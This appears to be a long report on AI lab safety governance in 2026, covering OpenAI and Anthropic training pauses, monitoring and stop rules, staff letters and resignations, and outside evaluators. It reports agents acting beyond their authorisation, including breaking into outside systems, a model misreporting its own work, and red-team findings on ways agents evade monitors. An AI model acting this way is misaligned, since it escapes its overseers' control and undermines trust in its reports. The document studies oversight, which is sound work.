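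Pausing outside evaluations was reasonable because the tests themselves had become a source of danger, but it set back oversight as much as the product. Such a pause stops the work of people who look for dangerous abilities. If training continues in the meantime, the company knows less about its newest models than it otherwise would.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. The company told Axios that it had needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

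The public learned of these pauses late. On 14 August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it described, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training was probably still in force that day. This did not strictly contradict the report, since stopping some training environments is different from stopping work on a model. But when OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, Anthropic appeared not to have paused.

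### OpenAI stops and restarts training

In July OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had acted without authorisation on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While dealing with this, OpenAI was developing Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework.

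Several halts overlapped, and each ended differently:

| What stopped | Who had to wait | What let work resume |
|---|---|---|
| Use of top models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, from July | Researchers with experiments under way | Staff cleared workloads one at a time, some only after changes |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Training teams, including some working on Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
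| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Teams building future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements; restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from August | Astra researchers and evaluators | A move to secured systems, with safety research going first |
| All training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use with tools, from 20 September | Nearly everyone working with those models | Repairs to the research systems; restarted on 1 October |

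OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it released its account of the first four pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company writes that "we" paused the work, but does not say who gave the order or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board was involved.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing needed to investigate the July incident had cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes the cost of idle training teams and the revenue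 OpenAI lost by releasing Astra later.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would permanently require computing equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors (the computing that models use to produce answers and actions). A team that uses 1,000 chips for monitored inference would need roughly another 200 for the monitors. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

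### Who can stop a training run

Under the new monitoring rules, staff can stop a run without first persuading an executive. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

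This means the people who want to continue have to justify it, whereas the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had to argue for every delay. The rule covers training and evaluation with tools for all of OpenAI's more capable models, and every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI tested the system on a recording of the July incident. The system raised an alert at a point in the recording more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but by the time of the test the designers knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

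On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside service without authorisation. Detection worked much better than the process for deciding to stop the run. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff missed the 30-minute limit by a wide margin if this was the highest level of alert, but the published accounts do not give its level.

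Eight days later OpenAI proposed that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. An automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody responded almost at once. The company has since built a central control that can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Someone still has to give the order, and a researcher whose run has taken weeks to prepare may want to be very sure before doing so.

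### Eleven days in September

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI stopped nearly all other work that let its most capable models use tools. This pause was shorter than the one in August but much broader, since it also covered evaluations and everyday use by staff.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still linked those systems to the outside. OpenAI had kept these links after July for routine purposes such as logging. The standard it had set for restarting in August was therefore too low, which the company learned only after another incident.

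OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, this time with no live internet access. The company had set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself that it had met them. It told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders had no chance to object before training resumed.

### The model that stayed on the shelf

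On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. A different model had been involved in the incident eight days earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

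The model had improved in another way, by giving up less readily on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within what the user had authorised. A product team judged on completed tasks would probably have seen the model as progress, so the decision depended on someone measuring the model's overstepping and having enough influence for the result to matter.

Holding back a finished or nearly finished model because of test results is better evidence of a working gate than the voluntary delay Anthropic announced in November. It also put the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the decision left Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5, in a strong position.

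The decision looks like less of a sacrifice given that GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new flagship. The company also hoped to train the same base model further for later releases. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a risk, so there was little conflict between safety and commercial interest. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved but the safety team opposed.

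### OpenAI's unfinished rules

OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which, according to Axios, dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved the model, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The paper proposed requiring staff to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

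Training teams would have to make their case in writing before every such run, whatever the model's score. Engineers could plan for the requirement from the start, and no one could avoid it by arguing that a model falls just short of a threshold. But a document required every time can become routine, as the shuttle programme's risk reviews did.

The proposal would also let any one of several senior people veto a run when reviewing its safety case. These reviewers would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The veto is stronger than the advisory group's recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. However, all the reviewers named are senior managers, and Mowshowitz would ideally have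 also given vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. OpenAI filled part of the gap on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. But the document says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves that oversight optional. OpenAI had changed its practice faster than its formal policy, the reverse of decoupling, but staff and outsiders still lacked one complete set of rules to hold it to.

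### Policy or management?

The scaling policies required few of these halts and reassignments. Anthropic's February policy promised a delay in only two competitive situations, and the company cited neither as a reason for its halts. Its roadmap did include company-wide security improvements, due in July 2027, so the April effort served a goal in the policy, but the urgency came from the security team's judgement about the threat.

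The Astra slowdown is the case most plausibly caused by a policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI applied stricter controls on 7 August, while the evidence was still uncertain, and concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described this as the framework "biting". However, the framework requires safeguards but not a pause, so managers still had to decide which work could continue.

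The two-week training pause is harder to classify. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but later wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its systems. OpenAI does not give exact dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was at the Critical level. The September halt clearly followed an incident. When discussing GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain and Altman spoke of standards for how a model should behave, and neither cited a capability threshold.

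*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Neither OpenAI's own staff nor engineers at rival companies can rely on OpenAI's managers to make the same choice next time. But the companies' policies mainly covered what users or thieves might do with a dangerous model, so managers who had waited for a rule to apply would have left the training systems running.

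Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than delay for a fixed period. By that measure, OpenAI's restart in August was too early. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' behaviour internally.

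Market pressure between these two companies was unusually weak that summer. Both had suffered incidents and, without any agreement, both stopped some training within weeks of each other, so each lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone. A company whose rival has had no incident may find a two-week stop much harder to justify.

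## Employee letters and resignations over safety culture, July to November 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were still investigating what their agents had done that summer, more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government for help. Over the next ten weeks, several people resigned in protest, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Most of the public complaints concerned the race between companies or working habits that no policy had changed, and few were about an employer breaking its scaling policy.

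### A letter the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. One such tool might be a way to verify that a rival has stopped a training run.

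They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow it. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

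The list of signatories that day, copied by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan signed for Anthropic, as did Nick Joseph, who had defended the company's first scaling policy two years earlier. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Several others at OpenAI listed their jobs as pre-training or reinforcement learning, so they were asking for a way to stop their own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder.

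Both companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its research pointed to the same need. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit it to act now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

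Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, thought the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed about the danger but thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth accepting to get the signatures. Fortune (2026) suggested that politics also played a part, since the government had recently restricted models from both companies.

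The letter was addressed to Washington and did not directly change engineering teams' work. It was fairly safe to sign, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. By contrast, every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of the 2026 letter, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have feared strangers on the internet.

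### From signing to leaving

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the July letter. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. Coxon feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control, and thought that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz credits him with prompting other employees to speak out, because people who had privately agreed with him saw that they could say so. That may be right, but the attack on Hugging Face and the July letter came first and could have had the same effect.

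Coxon's fear was close to the one his chief executive had just endorsed, but they disagreed about whether to keep building. Coxon's departure therefore shows how seriously some staff took the danger, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's engineers were ignoring the RSP.

Mrinank Sharma had come closer to making that charge in February, when he resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew (2026) reported that he had also felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Sharma did not say what the pressures were or why he was leaving, so his statements do not establish a link between the two events.

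At OpenAI, two people who left early in the year were more specific. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, objected to advertising in ChatGPT and doubted that the company would keep its promises about it once the revenue came in. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics, left in March over an agreement with the Pentagon. NPR (2026) reported her public statement that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither case involved a capability threshold, but Kalinowski, who praised Sam Altman and her colleagues, objected to the process. She wanted the company to deliberate before committing itself, which is also the purpose of a gate in a scaling policy.

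### The man who wrote the safety reports

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had led the drafting of its current safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson agreed with other leavers that AI companies were not careful enough, but he wanted to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding the problems, and then strengthening the safeguards. He thought this had worked for chatbots but made periodic failures inevitable with agents that act in the world, and that the failures were growing with the models. He saw the method as the work of people who had succeeded through extreme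 confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that their approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

He asked AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft in the air, nuclear reactors from melting down or the financial system from collapsing. He also said that before building significantly more capable systems, companies need new science to ensure that those systems will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

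In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson explained the first change with the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The passengers survive because other checks catch the mistake. If each of three checks misses one fault in ten and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but nearly one in ten may get through if all three rely on the same monitoring software. A company that adds checks therefore has to make sure they don't share a weakness.

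OpenAI's incident of 20 September fits Robinson's argument, because OpenAI detected it quickly but was slow to stop it. OpenAI then cut off live internet access before it restarted training, which added a second barrier of the kind Robinson had in mind.

The second change would be much harder to make. Robinson said on Ezra Klein's podcast that alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend, is a matter of science rather than engineering: "we don't know how". More staff and longer tests would help with an engineering problem, but nobody can predict when a scientific one will be solved, so a company that accepted his condition might have to stop building stronger models for an unknown time. Someone would also have to decide when the science was good enough.

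OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. He added that it was improving security, real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared partly supports his reply. But he mostly listed corrections, several of which followed incidents, and Robinson had complained that the company waits for problems before correcting them.

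Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, said the core of the criticism was correct. He remembered Robinson as a sober and productive colleague who had not arrived with fixed opinions about human extinction. Mowshowitz thought Robinson didn't go far enough, because the careful engineering Robinson wanted would not be sufficient for systems smarter than people.

The argument over iterative deployment was more useful. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's work on readiness for human-level AI, regretted helping to spread the idea. He wrote that a company should learn from experience what it can't learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known flaws speeds up only the shipping. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if further scaling is now too dangerous, people found that out through iterative deployment.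 A launch team can apply Brundage's distinction by listing the known faults before release and asking what it would learn about each one from users that it could not learn from its own tests.

Robinson's evidence has limits. He was not a programmer, and according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, his team turned what the engineers knew into documents that outsiders could follow. He therefore saw every major launch but knew the engineering only second-hand. He also used a public relations firm, though he said that the decision to speak was his own. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, some people online wanted anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know but wouldn't settle much, because having enough money to leave makes it easier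 both to be honest and to risk being wrong.

### Three dismissals

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had fired them for breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. It said its investigation had confirmed that they handled such information outside established procedures and damaged the trust its work requires.

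OpenAI did not say what the information was. Achiam, who had left the company in July, publicly objected to this. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he thought the kind of information was crucial to whether such a drastic and damaging step was justified. He was sympathetic to the researchers but spoke as an outsider, and he did not claim to know that they were innocent.

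Copying details of a training method for a future employer is misconduct at any company. California law may protect an employee who shows a regulator evidence of danger, depending on the employee's job, but it probably doesn't protect one who shows the same evidence to a journalist. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing which of these cases is closest to what happened.

Strict rules about information are also part of the safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to control who could see what after a summer of break-ins by its own agents, and letting safety staff ignore the rules would have weakened its security. But even if the dismissals were fair, they may have frightened other staff. An evaluator with a worrying result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, but not what they did, so the safest course for her is to show the result to nobody.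 OpenAI could have reduced this effect without revealing secrets by telling staff what the three had not been punished for.

### Rules in a weak culture, culture without rules

Mowshowitz wrote that the more he considered possible laws and commitments, the less hope he had that any would work without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get around a rule will succeed. The history of scaling policies mostly supports him, though how strongly depends on the kind of rule.

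A rule can work in a weak culture if following it takes little judgement. An engineer at Anthropic who thinks the security team is paranoid still can't reach the model weights until a colleague approves. A model is less able to escape from a training run with no live internet connection, whether or not the researchers believe in the danger. These rules can weaken too, but someone has to approve a request or grant an exception, which leaves a record.

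Rules that call for judgement depend more on the people following them. A company can require evaluators to look for dangerous abilities, but it can't easily require them to keep looking after the first reassuring result. The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about training tasks had a procedure to follow, but it also depended on them being suspicious.

Anthropic is the best test of whether a culture can hold without binding rules. In the autumn Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of reasons to doubt the company, and Amodei answered at length. Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange. Calvin's list included:

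- the February rewrite that gave up the promise to pause
- a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company
- a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later retracted in part, blaming incidents in which Claude attacked outsiders on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

Amodei replied with a list of what Anthropic had given up for safety. It had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and he thought the delay had probably erased much of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons blocked so much legitimate work that biologists joked about them and competitors advertised looser ones. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter to Congress better, and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility.

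These sacrifices are real evidence, because no promise to pause forced the company to hold Mythos back, and it lost money by doing so. But a few executives made these decisions, and they would have to choose the same way next time with a stock-market listing under way. Amodei also argued that Anthropic has far more influence on its rivals when it is at the frontier. If he is right, a long delay would reduce Anthropic's influence over safety as well as its revenue, and even sincere executives will find that hard to accept.

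Hiring can also weaken a safety culture. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's technical staff had a greater sense of responsibility than their counterparts at other companies, though he still thought they underrated the problem. Elsewhere in the company he met people who expected to "muddle through" because they ran things better than their rivals. This is one critic's impression, based on an unknown number of people who were willing to talk to him. The July letter partly contradicts it, since Anthropic's signatories include a recruiter and several salespeople. Still, new staff at a company of more than 5,000 can't all have joined because they feared catastrophe, and some of them will help set launch dates.

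Anthropic's policy now depends more on executives' judgement than on fixed conditions, so the company needs a better culture than it did when it was small.

Robinson's comparisons to nuclear plants and airlines suggest that companies don't entirely have to choose between rules and culture. Both industries have careful habits and regulators who can shut them down. He told WBOI that government could make redundancy an expectation, and he wrote that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. He disagreed with people who expect a new rule to be enough by itself.

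### The people who stayed

Most of the safety staff who signed in July stayed at their companies, as far as public announcements show. They expressed nearly as much alarm as the people who left. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misaligned models, worried that protective work would fall behind as new models arrived every few weeks. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether a model behaves well but cannot yet test "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

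The letter also supports the case for staying. If no company will stop alone, one employee's resignation won't make her company stop, but her work might make its next model safer. Jain is the clearest example. Two months after she signed, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results. If everyone who shared her concerns had resigned in July, fewer people would have been there to measure those results or insist that the company take them seriously.

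The same argument can justify staying no matter what happens, because there will always be another company that won't stop. Employees who rely on it could decide in advance what would make them leave, just as a company with a scaling policy is supposed to decide in advance what would make it pause.

Resignations also change the makeup of the team that remains. Suppose four people in a team of twelve are willing to object to a launch, and three of them quit. The share of likely objectors falls from a third to a ninth, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Gizmodo has remarked on how often OpenAI loses safety leaders. Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's testing in 2025, was among those who left in 2026. When a leader leaves, evaluators also have to start again with a new manager, as the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study did.

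### What signatures and silence can show

Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Trask of how many employees of each company had signed by the evening of 28 July. Trask searched the letter's website for each employer's name and took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
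| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figures are rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles rather than payroll records and include some Google signatories who work outside DeepMind, including one in Google's cloud business. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably lower.

The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign the letter did not necessarily disagree with it. Ten percent would have signed if 60% agreed and one in six of those signed, or if 20% agreed and half of those signed. The share who signed depends on both how many people agree and how easy it is for them to say so. Anthropic's higher figure may reflect more worried staff, or a chief executive whose signature made it safe for others to sign.

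People may stay silent because they are content, too busy to have read the letter, or convinced that it was too weak to sign. Others may depend on their employer for a visa or unvested shares. Senior researchers can find another job quickly and have more freedom to speak. Mowshowitz noticed that well-known people had signed at a much higher rate than everyone else.

People who resign publicly are an even less representative group. If one in ten of OpenAI's staff left in an ordinary year, that would be about a thousand people, and the press would hear from a handful. Reporters choose the ones with a warning. Someone who left because she was tired, or because she thought the safety staff were exaggerating, has no reason to write publicly about leaving.

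An anonymous survey by an outsider would measure opinion better, particularly if most staff answered and the results separated evaluators, training engineers and people in sales. The most useful questions would be about conduct rather than the future of humanity. A company could ask its engineers whether they had seen anyone skip a required test, and whether they would report it if they did. If it had asked in both September and November, a fall in the share who would report it would have suggested that dismissals like OpenAI's had made people afraid to speak.

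## Outside evaluators and a delayed training run, October to December 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, laptops and access to its internal systems. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's safety documents for more than a year, and its first full review had shown that an outsider can learn a lot by asking staff follow-up questions.

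### A question about training methods

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that help cause a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how its staff checked the argument by reading the unredacted draft and a critique of it by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, then asking the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing.

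One assumption concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic tries not to train on this reasoning, so that monitors can still read it for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem. METR said afterwards that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication.

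Nothing suggests that anyone had tried to hide this. The people who answered METR seem not to have known exactly how their colleagues had trained the model, which can happen even when everyone means to follow the policy. The question led to a correction in the report, but the following spring, Anthropic's staff found that some training runs had again touched the model's reasoning by accident.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but its review had limits. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic let METR contact them privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power, and it acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to mislead it.

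In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In May METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February finding on automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind that finding provided little evidence about overall risk.

### Six people inside Anthropic

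Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry on 12 September, as the first of three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The other two were for democratic governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised something similar.

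On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so each signatory can still choose its own evaluator and decide how much to show.

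Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture, although Anthropic intends to share architecture after internal approval when there is a strong enough reason.

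The company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This encouragement may matter as much as the computer access. An engineer who isn't sure whether she may show a document to an outsider will probably keep it to herself, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. In return, the six evaluators have signed binding agreements. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

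So far only METR has the highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level at which evaluators see more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and worked on devices that never left the building. CNA reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including ways for agents to avoid monitoring or get around restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators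 have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public.

METR has now worked under four different sets of terms:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, August to October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers and one staff interview | Confidential details; METR judged the cuts reasonable |
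| OpenAI pilot, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | Anything sensitive; evaluators could not independently disclose the cuts |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, August to October 2026 | Internal data on training and unreleased models, and about 15 interviews | Anything not public; METR could say whether its findings depended on the cuts |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Only agreed categories; METR can dispute the cuts in public |

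### Too few people, too many secrets

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small would use most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that no press release would ever mention the parts nobody reviewed. Anthropic has more than 900 employees for each evaluator, by the LinkedIn count used for the July letter.

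Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Krell thought the comparison counted against the company, because banks get larger teams and an inspection process that has developed over decades. Bank examiners also have more power, because they work for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation, and they can publish criticism but can't stop a training run.

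Still, a few people can find a lot if they ask about the right things. In 2025, a small team working from outside Anthropic uncovered the training problem. Its question was useful because METR had already worked out which facts the company's argument depended on. Six people can't vouch for areas they never examined, so readers of their reports will need to know which areas those are. Krell suggested adding evaluators as models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped such access would become standard.

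The disagreement over trade secrets is harder to resolve. Details of how a company trains its models may help a rival, but an evaluator may need them to judge the risk. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Companies also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to competitors. They have some reason to be careful, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

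METR does not take payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. It still needs the company's continued cooperation, which might tempt it to be gentle in its evaluations. There is little sign of this so far. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic invited it back on better terms.

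### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR did not present any of its publications over the next few weeks as the embedded team's work. On 20 October it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. On 5 November it published a review of the report's section on automated research and a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

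METR examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

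Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents gave them little thought.

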